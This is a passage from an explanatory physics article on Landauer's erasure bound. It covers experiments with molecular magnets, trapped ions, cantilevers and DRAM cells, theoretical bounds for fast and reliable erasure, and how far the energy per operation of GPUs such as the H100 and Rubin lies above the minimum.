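*Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (2017) describes a test on a crystal of Fe₈, a molecule whose eight iron atoms act together as one magnet. The experimenters changed two magnetic fields in four steps. The first step raised one field to 2 teslas and erased the bits, and the other three stored the new value. The experimenters calculated the work from the crystal's magnetic susceptibility, a measure of how strongly its magnetization responds to a small change in field. The work came close to Landauer's bound even at high speed because the magnets could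 tunnel through the energy barrier between their two states instead of waiting for heat to carry them over it. The 2-tesla field made this tunneling much easier.

*Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) used one calcium ion, held in place by electric fields, as the memory. Two of the ion's internal energy levels stored the bit, and its vibration served as the surroundings. A laser connected the two, letting entropy pass from the bit to the vibration. The vibration gains and loses energy in equal units called phonons, so the experimenters calculated the heat from the change in the average number of phonons. They measured the energy that reached the surroundings, whereas the bead experiments inferred it from the memory's motion. Surroundings this small warm up as they absorb heat, which raises the minimum slightly above kT ln 2 at the starting temperature, and the experiment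 tested a version of the bound that accounts for this.

Other experiments have run the process in reverse, as Szilárd's engine does. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes one in which Koski and colleagues used one bit of information about the position of a single electron in a metal box, at about 0.1 K, to extract nearly kT ln 2 of work. At that temperature kT ln 2 is about 10⁻²⁴ J, some 3,000 times less than at room temperature.

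### Erasing in milliseconds

The bead experiments are slow because water resists the bead's movement. A group in Lyon that includes Ludovic Bellon instead uses a cantilever, a microscopic springboard that vibrates in air about a thousand times a second. A feedback loop pulls its tip toward one of two positions, separated by an energy barrier of 12.5 kT. In the most precise test so far, the group came within 1% of Landauer's bound with erasures lasting about a fifth of a second.

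Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, measured how the work grows as the erasure gets faster. For slow erasures, the work follows the same rule as for the beads, kT × (0.693 + B/τ), where τ is the erasure's duration and B is a time that depends on the device. The table lists how long an erasure must last to reach a given energy, calculated from each experiment's fitted B. The longest times for the beads are extrapolations.

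| Memory | B | Time to erase at twice the bound | Time to erase at 10% above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bead in a laser trap (Bérut and colleagues) | 8.15 s | 12 s | 2 minutes |
| Particle in a feedback trap (Jun and colleagues) | 21 s | 30 s | 5 minutes |
| Cantilever in air (Barros and colleagues) | 3.9 ms | 5.6 ms | 56 ms |

The cantilever is about 2,000 times faster than the bead at the same energy.

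The rule stops working when the erasure takes less than about 2 milliseconds, the time the cantilever needs to exchange heat with the air. Barros and colleagues used machine learning to look for good procedures in this range. In a simulation, a neural network controlled the position of the dips and the height of the hump, and a program kept the networks that used the least work and made the fewest errors. The team then ran the best procedures on the real cantilever. In earlier work with an erasure lasting 0.9 milliseconds, the time of a single vibration, the learned procedure had needed a quarter of the work of the group's hand-designed one. It failed less than about 1% of the time, at speeds where the hand-designed procedure was useless.

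The work rises more slowly at these speeds because the heat has no time to escape. Squeezing two possible positions into one then doubles the cantilever's temperature. Its average energy starts at kT, so the doubling takes kT of work instead of 0.693 kT. The team compared the learned procedures with an idealized one that needs kT × (1 + 1.1/τ), where τ is the erasure's duration in vibrations. For an erasure lasting one vibration this is 2.1 kT, whereas the rule for slow erasures would give 4.9 kT. The learned procedures came close to the idealized one but always used more work. The idealized procedure is a benchmark, and a designer with full control over the shape of the dips might do slightly better.

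These fast erasures also leave the memory hot, and it then releases the extra energy into the air as heat. Even a millisecond is about a million times longer than a processor's clock cycle.

### Erasures below kT ln 2

Several groups have reported erasing a bit with less than kT ln 2 of energy, or proposed ways to do it. The general bound is T times the entropy the memory loses, and it applies to any erasure in which the surroundings start in equilibrium and statistically independent of the memory. In each case, either the memory loses less than k ln 2 of entropy or the surroundings fail to meet one of those conditions.

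Dips of unequal width belong to the first group, and writing the next random bit uses up the saving. Talukdar and colleagues also analyzed dips that overlap. The minimum then depends on the distance from the midpoint to the center of a dip, divided by how widely the particle wanders around that center. At a ratio of 5 or more, the minimum is practically kT ln 2. At about 2, it is noticeably lower, but the particle is on the wrong side of the midpoint about 2% of the time, so the memory never held a full readable bit. Below 1, the two dips merge, leaving no memory. The bead experiments had ratios of about 20, so overlap did not affect them.

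The general form also depends on using the right entropy formula for a memory that is out of equilibrium. *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (2017) reports measurements that agree with the usual Gibbs-Shannon formula.

Another method starts with a memory that is out of equilibrium. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, cite an experiment that did this with levitated particles. Such a memory holds extra usable energy, like a compressed spring, which can be used for the erasure. Preparing the memory requires that energy, so a computer that erases the same memory repeatedly has to supply it every time.

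A theoretical proposal changes the surroundings instead. In a "squeezed" heat bath, the random kicks are weaker than normal in one respect and stronger in another, and timing the erasure to exploit the weaker part could in principle bring the minimum down to zero. These surroundings are not in equilibrium, so kT ln 2 does not apply. Keeping them squeezed uses energy, and the second law still holds once that energy is included. Dago and Bellon also mention quantum systems in which information flows back from the surroundings into the memory. In these systems, the surroundings are no longer independent of the data, and the minimum can be higher or lower.

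Dago and Bellon's own experiment used a cantilever like the one above. Normally the feedback loop switches from one dip to the other at the moment the tip crosses the midpoint. They made it switch slightly late, after the tip had gone 0.17 of its normal thermal wobble past the midpoint, a distance of roughly 0.2 nanometers. By then the tip had climbed a little way up the side of its old dip, and the switch dropped it to a lower point in the new one. Each crossing therefore took energy out of the tip. In their units, with the dips 0.75 to either side of the midpoint, the loss is:

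2 × 0.75 × 0.17 ≈ 0.26 kT

Repeated crossings cooled the tip below the surrounding air temperature. Over a two-second erasure, the effective temperature averaged 78% of room temperature, so the expected minimum was 0.78 × 0.693 kT ≈ 0.54 kT. The experimenters measured 0.53 ± 0.005 kT of work and, separately, 0.54 ± 0.02 kT of heat. Switching early warmed the tip instead and raised the work to 0.89 kT.

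The work saved by switching late is offset by the work needed to clear the feedback loop's memory. To switch late, the loop has to store which side the tip came from, which makes it a small version of Maxwell's demon. Dago and Bellon illustrate this with an extreme case in which the delay is very long. The tip would stay in its original dip until halfway through the erasure, when the procedure replaces the two dips with one, and the measured work would be zero. But the loop would still hold one random bit recording the original dip, and clearing that bit would take exactly kT ln 2. They conclude that the bound remains universal.

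### The energy outside the memory

All of these figures leave out the energy used by the equipment that controls the memory. In a 40-second erasure with the laser at 15 milliwatts, the beam delivers 0.6 J, more than 10²⁰ times the heat that the bead releases. Hong and colleagues also did not count the energy used to generate their magnetic fields, and they note that any practical device will lose energy generating them.

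Experiments bear on the dispute over whether steps without erasure can dissipate almost no energy, but they did not measure losses in the apparatus that drives the step. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing anything and lost much less than kT ln 2. According to *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, one reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT released only 0.01 kT. Norton's minimum of about 3 kT for a step that reliably finishes is 300 times larger. Both can be true if the remaining energy is lost in the driving apparatus. The measurements do show that the charge itself can move almost without loss, which is the first thing reversible computing needs.

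The tests confirm Landauer's bound for a few memories that researchers built to reach it, mostly by erasing slowly. A CMOS logic gate discharges to ground in a fraction of a nanosecond, and these experiments give no evidence that it could work near kT ln 2. A measurement on DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, comes closer to commercial hardware. The next section covers that measurement and the extra energy that speed and reliability require.

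## Adding the costs of errors, speed and circuit design

The slow-erasure experiments came close to 0.7 kT, but a working chip also has to be fast and almost never get a bit wrong. The required reliability determines how much energy a signal must carry, and the circuit's design determines how much of that energy turns into heat. In theory, speed adds much less to the energy used than either of these.

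### The signal energy of a reliable bit

Take a bit whose wrong state lies an energy E above its right state. Once the bit has settled at temperature T, the chance of finding it in the wrong state is 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)), the formula that applied to the tilted dips. When E is many times kT, this is almost exactly e^(−E/kT). Setting it equal to a target error rate ε and solving for E gives:

E ≈ kT ln(1/ε)

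- For one error in 10¹⁵, ln(10¹⁵) = 15 × 2.303 ≈ 34.5, so E ≈ 35 kT, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. That is 50 times Landauer's bound.
- For one error in 10²⁵, E ≈ 58 kT, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, which is 83 times the bound.

Cutting the error rate from one in 10¹⁵ switches to one in 10²⁵ takes only two-thirds more energy. Chips need such low rates because they switch so often. If 10 billion gates each switch a billion times a second, the chip makes 10¹⁹ switches a second. It would make 10,000 errors every second at the higher rate, and about one every 12 days at the lower rate.

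A stored bit has a similar problem, because thermal kicks can push it over the barrier between its two states. If a bit gets 10¹² kicks a second, a barrier of 35 kT holds for about 17 minutes on average, and one of 58 kT holds for about 300,000 years.

### How the signal energy becomes heat

A large signal energy does not have to produce much heat. The slow four-step routine can reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ by raising the wrong dip to 34.5 kT, and it still releases only 0.693 kT of heat, because the particle has almost certainly left the wrong dip long before the dip gets that high.

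Suppose the operator instead lowers the hump, suddenly raises the wrong dip by 34.5 kT, waits, and then drops it back. With random bits, the particle is in the wrong dip half the time. The sudden rise then lifts it by 34.5 kT, and it releases all of that energy as heat when it falls into the other dip. The average heat per bit is ½ × 34.5 kT ≈ 17 kT.

Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Refining Landauer's Stack*, showed that this loss is typical of a whole class of procedures, those whose controls follow the same pattern forward and backward in time. The jump up and back down is one of them. Their proof uses a general theorem about random motion, which relates the work spent on a change to how likely the change is, compared with how likely the opposite change is when the controls run backward. With symmetric controls, running them backward makes no difference. A particle in the wrong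 dip crosses over almost every time, and a particle in the right dip crosses the other way with probability ε. The ratio is 1/ε, and half of all random bits have to make the crossing, so:

average work ≥ ½ kT ln(1/ε)

Going slowly does not reduce this cost, because the formula does not depend on time. The four-step routine avoids the cost because its steps are not the same in reverse. It lowers the hump before tilting and raises the hump before undoing the tilt, so running the steps backwards would turn a known bit into a random one.

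Wimsatt and colleagues put the error rate of DRAM at about 10⁻²² per write and give the energy required as 66 kT, but their formula gives ½ × 50.7 ≈ 25 kT. They argue that the formula applies to modern computers because clock pulses are symmetric in time. It fits these computers only loosely, since the proof assumes a memory that rests in one of two stable energy wells, and neither a DRAM cell nor a logic gate does.

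A CMOS gate switches by connecting its output directly to the full supply voltage or to ground. Because the voltage changes in a single jump, the whole ½CV² turns into heat. If the signal needs tens of kT to be reliable, the gate loses tens of kT every time it switches, however few bits it erases.

### What speed adds

Slow erasures release an extra amount of heat proportional to 1/duration, as the bead and cantilever experiments found. Zhen, Egloff and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time*, derived a minimum for this extra work that does not depend on the kind of hardware:

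extra work ≥ kT × [D + (1 − 2ε)²/(μτ)]

Here τ is the duration of the erasure and ε is its error rate. μ is the sum of the rates at which the surroundings flip the bit from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, averaged over the erasure, so it measures how quickly the bit responds. D measures how far the bit still is from equilibrium when the erasure ends, and is zero if the bit has settled. For a bit with probabilities P₀ and P₁ whose equilibrium values are γ₀ and γ₁, D is P₀ ln(P₀/γ₀) + P₁ ln(P₁/γ₁). The result assumes that the bit starts in equilibrium, equally likely to be 0 or 1.

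If μ is 10¹⁰ per second and the erasure takes a nanosecond, then μτ = 10. When ε and D are negligible, the extra work is at least 0.1 kT, for a total of about 0.79 kT. For a ten-nanosecond erasure, the minimum extra work is 0.01 kT.

For quick erasures this minimum is too low to be useful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound*, found a stricter one:

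heat ≥ kT × (ln 2 + arctanh v), with v = 1/(2A)

A is the average number of times the bit flips, in either direction, during the erasure. It cannot be less than ½, because half of random bits have to flip at least once. The formula assumes a perfect erasure. With errors, v is (½ − ε)/A, and both terms change slightly. The function arctanh v equals ½ ln[(1 + v)/(1 − v)]. It is close to v when v is small, which gives back the 1/duration rule, and it grows without limit as v approaches 1.

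The table works this out for a bit that flips 10¹⁰ times a second on average.

| Duration | A | v | Extra heat, strict minimum | Extra heat, 1/duration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 kT | 0.05 kT |
| 0.1 ns | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 kT | 0.5 kT |
| 0.055 ns | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.5 kT | 0.91 kT |
| 0.05 ns | 0.5 | 1 | no upper limit | 1 kT |

Lee and colleagues conclude that practical computers work close to v = 1, because in a fast and reliable erasure each wrong bit flips once and never flips back, so the heat should be much higher than the 1/duration rule suggests. That is right about the direction, but the logarithm grows slowly. The most efficient procedures in their analysis keep a constant ratio c between flips toward the right state and flips away from it, and the extra heat is then ½ kT ln c. For a bit with a fixed response rate μ, their equations also give the duration:

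μτ = [c ln(1/2ε) + ln 2]/(c − 1)

With an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and c = 10, the erasure takes 37.7 times 1/μ and releases 0.69 + 1.15 ≈ 1.8 kT. No procedure can reach that error rate in less than 33.8 times 1/μ, because the bit needs that long to respond even to a very large tilt. An erasure 11% slower than the fastest possible one can therefore release less than 2 kT. By this calculation, an erasure can be both fast and reliable without releasing tens of kT.

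To reach the theoretical minimum energy for a finite duration, the operator has to start with an energy difference of 2.3 kT and raise it smoothly to about 37 kT, in step with the falling chance that the bit is wrong. Researchers at the University of Tokyo reported in December 2025 that they had reached the minimum this way, using a microscopic particle and a laser trap whose shape they could change rapidly. A logic gate can't raise the energy difference smoothly because it has only two voltages to connect to.

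The response rate need not stay fixed either. Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, simulated a cell of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. An SRAM cell consists of two inverters that hold each other in place and two transistors that connect them to the outside. Raising the gate voltage of those two transistors lets electrons through faster, so the number of flips need not fall as the erasure gets shorter. They used machine learning to find the procedures that waste the least energy at an error rate of 0.5%. The wasted energy fell as the erasure got faster and leveled off at about 4 kT, on top of the 0.7 kT minimum. Making the erasure ten times faster required raising the gate voltage by only about 0.07 volts.

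Fast erasure produces less heat here because an SRAM cell always leaks current through its inverters and therefore produces heat for as long as the erasure lasts. The simulation assumes ideal transistors and counts only heat produced inside the cell, which leaves out the energy needed to drive the control lines. An error rate of 0.5% is also very high for a computer. Lowering the supply voltage reduces the waste further, but exponentially shortens the time the cell can hold its bit.

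### Counting electrons in a DRAM cell

Researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT measured how much heat a real semiconductor memory releases when it is operated slowly, using a cell with the same circuit as DRAM. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (Shimizu, Chida and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which NTT (2026) calls the first simultaneous measurement of heat and entropy in such a cell at the scale of single electrons.

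A DRAM cell has one capacitor and one transistor, which connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline. The bitline's voltage determines how much charge the capacitor takes up. In NTT's device, the transistor channel was a silicon wire about 30 nanometers wide and 13 thick, and the capacitance was about 10⁻¹⁷ farads, 1/600 of the textbook inverter's. A second transistor next to the capacitor served as a sensor. Its current changed by a visible step whenever one electron entered or left the capacitor. The team kept the cell's transistor almost switched off so that electrons crossed slowly enough to count.

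The capacitor's charging energy, E_c = e²/2C, is the energy needed to put a single electron on it when it is neutral, where e is the charge of an electron and C is the capacitance. The team measured it as 8.2 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). At 300 K, kT is 25.9 meV, about three times larger, so thermal noise continually moved a few electrons on and off the capacitor. The spread in the number of electrons corresponded to a temperature of 305 ± 5 K, close to the stage's 300 K, which suggests that the sensor barely heated the cell.

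The bit was 1 if the capacitor held at least one extra electron and 0 otherwise. Each cycle had three stages:

1. Write a 0 in half the cycles and a 1 in the other half, then quickly return the bitline to its midpoint voltage, at which the capacitor holds 0.5 extra electrons on average.
2. Keep the bitline at the midpoint until the capacitor settles.
3. Slowly sweep the bitline to the voltage for a 1, and wait again.

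The last two stages are the erasure, and they are the same whatever the bit held before. The team ran 1,998 cycles and worked out the heat one electron at a time. When an electron leaves the capacitor, it releases the difference between its energy there and its energy on the bitline. For example, when the capacitor goes from three extra electrons to two at the midpoint voltage, the heat is:

8.2 × [(3 − 0.5)² − (2 − 0.5)²] = 8.2 × 4 ≈ 33 meV ≈ 1.25 kT

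In one set of cycles, the writing voltages put the average charge 3.7 electrons to either side of the midpoint. The charge then has to fall back to the midpoint, and the team's model gives the average heat as E_c × 3.7² ≈ 112 meV, or about 4.3 kT. At that setting about one erasure in 700 fails. The minimum heat for that error rate is 0.68 kT, so the cell releases about six times the minimum. The measurements agreed well with the model over the whole range of voltages. Writing the bits further apart reduced the errors but increased the heat even more.

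Nearly all the heat came from the second stage, when the capacitor settled to the midpoint, and almost none from the slow sweep. Waiting longer would not have reduced the heat. Cells that started as 0 and cells that started as 1 settled at different speeds but released the same total heat.

### Why a single bowl cannot reach the bound

Landauer's particle has two energy minima, but a capacitor has only one. The capacitor's energy is E_c × (n − n₀)², where n is the number of extra electrons and n₀ is the value of n with the lowest energy, set by the bitline voltage. Plotted against n, this is a single bowl. Changing the bitline voltage slides the bowl sideways, and changing the transistor's gate voltage only alters how fast electrons cross the transistor, so neither creates a second minimum.

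In a collection of random bits, half the cells sit well to the left of the midpoint and half well to the right. This is an equilibrium for two dips, so lowering the hump between them slowly releases no heat. A single bowl has no voltage at which this arrangement is an equilibrium. The transistor can hold the charge in place for a while by staying off, but as soon as it conducts, the charge runs down to the bottom of the bowl and all the energy from that fall becomes heat, however slowly it happens.

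This is also why DRAM loses its data. The cell stores its bit in a state that tends to collapse, and the transistor only delays this. Shimizu and colleagues note that one could equally blame the quick return of the bitline at the end of the previous write, since that step leaves the charge away from its lowest-energy state.

The problem arises when the operator does not know the bit. An operator who knew it could set the bitline to the capacitor's voltage before turning on the transistor, then sweep both voltages together, losing almost nothing. Reversible circuits depend on a version of this technique.

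### The heat at realistic error rates

Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, worked out how the heat depends on the error rate. When the charging energy is well below kT, the number of electrons follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = √(kT/2E_c). An error rate of ε requires the two written values to be zσ away from the midpoint, where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a fraction ε in the tail. The heat is then:

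E_c × (zσ)² = ½ z² kT

For ε = 10⁻¹⁵, z is 7.94 and the heat is 31.5 kT. For ε = 10⁻²⁵, z is 10.4 and the heat is 54 kT. Both heats are close to kT ln(1/ε) and don't depend on the capacitance, as long as the capacitor's charging energy stays small.

They apply to a cell that goes through the midpoint. A cell that switches abruptly between its two full voltages needs more energy. Noise causes an error if it moves the voltage halfway, which takes only a quarter of the energy of the full voltage. The full energy ½CV² must therefore be four times as large, about 126 kT for an error probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and 217 kT for 10⁻²⁵. A random bit needs to change only half the time, so the average heat is CV²/4, or 63 and 109 kT.

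Shimizu and colleagues also found that, in theory, a slow erasure can reach Landauer's bound if the charging energy is much larger than kT. The capacitor can then hold only zero or one extra electron, so it has just two states and the bowl-shaped energy curve no longer matters. At an error rate of 2.6%, the charging energy has to be about four times kT, which NTT's device would reach at about 25 K. Reaching that ratio at room temperature would take a capacitor of less than 10⁻¹⁸ farads. Applying the same formulas to an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ raises the ratio to about 20, which this device would reach at about 5 K. A bit made of one electron is also hard to read, because an ordinary DRAM chip senses a bit by releasing its charge onto a much larger wire.

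Nobody has published a measurement that confirms this. Yamamoto mentions in *MERIT internship (domestic) report* that the NTT group ran the erasure at 25 K in early 2025, but gives no results.

### How far the DRAM result extends

Shimizu and colleagues infer that the same limit probably applies to most modern electronics, because nearly all circuits are made of transistors and capacitors, and a DRAM cell is the smallest unit of that kind. They tested only one type of circuit, in which the electrons were far slower and the capacitor far smaller than in commercial memory. They left logic gates and SRAM for later work.

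The inference is strongest for DRAM. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, simulated a DRAM cell and used an optimization program to shape the voltages on both control lines. The best procedures were slow, but their heat still leveled off far above Landauer's bound. Chen and Limmer give the level as CV²/4, the same as for abrupt switching, although a cell that settles at the midpoint first should lose half that. Either way, the loss is a fixed fraction of the capacitor's energy. The simulation supports the reasoning but is not independent evidence about hardware, since both describe the capacitor in the same way.

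The physics of logic gates supports the same conclusion. A gate's output is also a capacitance with a single energy minimum, which the supply and ground shift abruptly between two voltages. The resulting ½CV² loss follows from ordinary circuit theory and needs little support from the NTT experiment. The experiment also shows that slowing down is not enough if the circuit has to erase the old value without using it.

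The single-bowl argument is weakest for SRAM, because the cell's two inverters create two stable states. The cell holds them only while current flows, so its erasure is never in equilibrium either, but for a different reason. Chen and Limmer found that erasing an SRAM cell releases the least heat at an intermediate duration, about CV² for a cell with a fairly high supply voltage. With their capacitance and a supply of 0.16 volts, that is 360 kT. Basile and Proesmans reached a few kT only by assuming a very small capacitance and voltage. The single-bowl argument does not cover either result.

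### From one bit to a logic gate

A transistor in a logic circuit also needs a minimum signal to turn off properly. Frank, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Reversible Devices and Systems Implications*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, put it at about 1 electronvolt, or roughly 40 kT, on the gate of the smallest possible transistor. With less, thermal noise would let too much current leak through. A logic gate in a fast circuit has to charge much more than one such transistor, and they estimate the overhead at a factor of about 500. That gives 500 electronvolts for each bit of logic:

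500 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J ≈ 20,000 kT

Frank and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude estimate. The factor of 500 is much larger than the contribution from errors or speed, and it comes from engineering, so better design could reduce it. How much conventional chips can still improve depends partly on the voltage and wiring limits behind this factor.

The table lists the costs in order, at 300 K. The entries for erasure are averages over random bits.

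| Situation | Heat at one error in 10¹⁵ | Heat at one error in 10²⁵ | Multiple of Landauer's bound (at 10¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state bit, erased very slowly | 0.69 kT | 0.69 kT | 1 |
| Two-state bit, erased almost as fast as it can respond, with ideal control | 1.8 kT | 1.8 kT | 2.7 |
| Two-state bit, erased with controls that are symmetric in time | 17 kT | 29 kT | 25 |
| DRAM-type cell, erased slowly through the midpoint | 32 kT | 54 kT | 45 |
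| Whole signal energy kT ln(1/ε) lost at each switch | 35 kT | 58 kT | 50 |
| Smallest transistor gate with low leakage, each switch | about 40 kT | no separate estimate | about 56 |
| Capacitor bit, erased by abrupt switching | 63 kT | 109 kT | 91 |
| Logic gate in a fast CMOS circuit, near the practical limit | about 20,000 kT | no separate estimate | about 28,000 |

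## Measuring how far today's chips are above the minimum

Published estimates of the gap between real chips and Landauer's bound run from a factor of about a thousand to more than ten billion, and one reaches 5 × 10¹⁹. They mostly agree about the hardware but differ because some compare the bound with one transistor and others with one logic gate, one arithmetic operation, or one token (a word fragment, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text). Some authors also divide by the minimum for a single bit, and others by the minimum for several.

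The multiples below use the bound at 300 K. For a chip running at 75 °C they would be about 14% lower.

### One transistor and one gate

The smallest ratios come from single transistors. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, simulated the newest type of transistor, in which the gate wraps all the way around thin sheets of silicon, and calculated a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads. At 0.7 volts, one change of state dissipates:

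½CV² = 0.5 × 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 0.7² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

This is 16 attojoules (aJ), or 5,500 times the bound. Mamaluy and colleagues instead quote CV², the energy of a full charge and discharge, as 30 to 50 aJ. Many published figures differ by a factor of two because some use ½CV² and others use CV². *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) gives the smallest gate energy of a 2022 process as about 5 aJ, or 1,700 times the bound. Estimates near a thousand times the bound are for devices like these.

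Frank and Edwards estimate that a logic signal takes 30 to 40 times the energy of the bare transistor channels, because of the rest of the cell, the wires and the other gates on the output. They expect the energy of a typical logic signal to reach its minimum, about 0.2 fJ, around 2030. That is 70,000 times the bound, and today's gates use somewhat more. Ho and colleagues list 100 aJ to 100 fJ for switching a CMOS gate, or 35,000 to 35 million times the bound. Thornton's figure for an ordinary gate, a million times the bound, falls inside that range.

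Dividing a gate's energy by the bound for one bit is a convention, because different gates lose different numbers of bits.

### How many bits a multiplication loses

Ho and colleagues describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers using 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. The adders sum the outputs of the AND gates. A half adder adds two bits and a full adder adds three, and each outputs the total as a two-bit number.

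We can count the bits lost by assuming that every gate receives independent random inputs, keeps its output and discards its inputs. A full adder has eight equally likely input patterns. One gives a total of 0, three give 1, three give 2, and one gives 3. A total of 1 or 2 therefore occurs three-quarters of the time and loses log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because three patterns could have produced it. Totals of 0 and 3 lose nothing, so the average loss is 1.19 bits. An AND gate also loses 1.19 bits on average, because three of its four input patterns give 0. A half adder loses one bit when the total is 1, which happens half the time, so its average loss is 0.5 bits.

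| Part | Number | Bits lost by each | Bits lost altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 16 | 1.19 | 19.0 |
| Full adder | 8 | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| Half adder | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Whole multiplier | | | 30.5 |

The minimum heat by this count is:

30.5 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻²⁰ J

The count of 30 lost bits exceeds the circuit's 8 input bits because each input bit feeds four AND gates, and the four copies are counted as separate random bits, each erased independently. The count is also a few bits too high, because an AND gate outputs 0 three times in four, so the adders' inputs hold less than one bit each.

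Treating the multiplier as a single step gives a much smaller loss. There are 256 equally likely pairs of 4-bit numbers. If the circuit keeps the full product and discards the pair, the loss depends on how many pairs give that product. Only 15 × 15 gives 225, so nothing is lost. Six pairs give 12, which loses log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and 31 pairs give 0, which loses 4.95 bits. The average loss over all 256 pairs is 1.9 bits, which sets a minimum energy of 5.5 × 10⁻²¹ J. The gate-by-gate minimum is 16 times higher, entirely because the gates discard intermediate results.

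The basic step in a neural network is the multiply-and-add, which multiplies a stored weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. If the weight and the input stay in memory, subtracting their product from the new total recovers the old one, so the step loses no information. Rounding the final total can discard some bits, but few per step. For example, a chip that adds 1,000 products in a 24-bit total and rounds the result to 4 bits discards at most 20 bits, or 0.02 per multiply-and-add.

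A 4-bit multiplication therefore has a minimum of 88 zJ, 5.5 zJ or almost nothing, depending on what the machine keeps. The gate-by-gate figure of 88 zJ best describes present chips, because their gates overwrite their inputs. Adding a product to a 24-bit total takes about 24 full adders, which by the same count lose 24 × 1.19 ≈ 29 bits. Chip makers count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so about 30 bits is a fair minimum for each operation at this precision.

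### Two chips at the same precision

NVIDIA's H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, and dates from 2022. Ho and colleagues give its peak speed as 989 × 10¹² FP16 operations per second and its power as 700 watts:

700 ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.71 × 10⁻¹² J

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same efficiency, 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. It gives 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule for Meta's MTIA chip, or 0.48 pJ per operation.

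The H100's distance from Landauer's bound depends on how many lost bits are counted per operation. At 0.71 pJ per FP16 operation, the chip uses 250 million times the bound for one bit. Counting the 16 bits lost when a chip keeps only a 16-bit product lowers the ratio to 15 million. The loss summed over every gate is about 490 bits, based on Ho and colleagues' factor of 16 between FP4 and FP16. That raises the minimum to 1.4 aJ and lowers the ratio to about 500,000.

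NVIDIA lists a training speed of 35 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second for Rubin, its 2026 processor, but gives no power figure for a single processor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that NVIDIA first announced 1.8 kilowatts and, according to an unofficial source, later raised it to 2.3. At those power levels, Rubin would use 51 or 66 fJ per FP4 operation.

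NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin processors provides a check. It allows 2.5 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the other equipment, or 71 fJ per operation. But the site may not be able to run every processor at full speed, since Hashrate Index lists a rack of 72 at 190 to 230 kilowatts, or 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per processor. The public figures don't support an estimate much more precise than 50 to 70 fJ.

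Energy per operation appears to fall by a factor of 11 to 14 from the H100 at FP16 to Rubin at FP4, mostly because the arithmetic is less precise. The next table compares the two chips at the same precision, using peak speeds.

| Number format | H100, 700 W | Rubin, 1.8 to 2.3 kW | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.71 pJ | 0.45 to 0.58 pJ | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.35 pJ | 0.10 to 0.13 pJ | 2.7 to 3.4 times |
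| FP4 | no FP4 hardware | 0.051 to 0.066 pJ | |

The FP16 row probably understates the progress, because Rubin's designers favored short formats. Rubin is 4.4 times faster in FP8 than in FP16, while the H100 is only 2 times faster. The FP8 row is the fairer comparison for AI work, but even the FP8 improvement falls a little short of Epoch AI's historical trend of 40% a year, which would give a factor of 3.8 in four years.

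Using shorter number formats lowers the energy per operation but does not bring the chip closer to its minimum. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin uses about 410,000 times the gate-by-gate minimum for an FP16 operation and about 750,000 times the minimum for an FP4 operation. The ratio is higher for FP4 because the minimum falls by a factor of 16 between the formats, while Rubin's energy falls by less.

Peak speeds can also be misleading because some include operations that the chip skips. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 × 10¹² FP16 operations per second, twice the figure above, and notes that this assumes sparsity. The chip reaches that rate only when many of the numbers are zeros that it can skip. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second for Rubin also assumes sparsity.

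Real workloads run below the dense peak. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, cite throughput of 45 to 55% of peak for GPU clusters. At that rate, an H100 drawing its full 700 watts would use 1.3 to 1.6 pJ per useful FP16 operation. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, cooling, power conversion and idle equipment multiply a data center's energy use by a further 1.1 to 1.5.

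### The price of moving a number

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the energy use of the A100, the H100's predecessor, by component, which dividing power by speed cannot do. It combines published measurements of each component, multiplying the component's energy per unit of work by the amount of work it did, and then adds idle power. The totals differed from the measured energy of language models running on real GPUs by an average of 3.0 to 6.8%, depending on the type of run, although the component energies were not adjusted to fit those runs.

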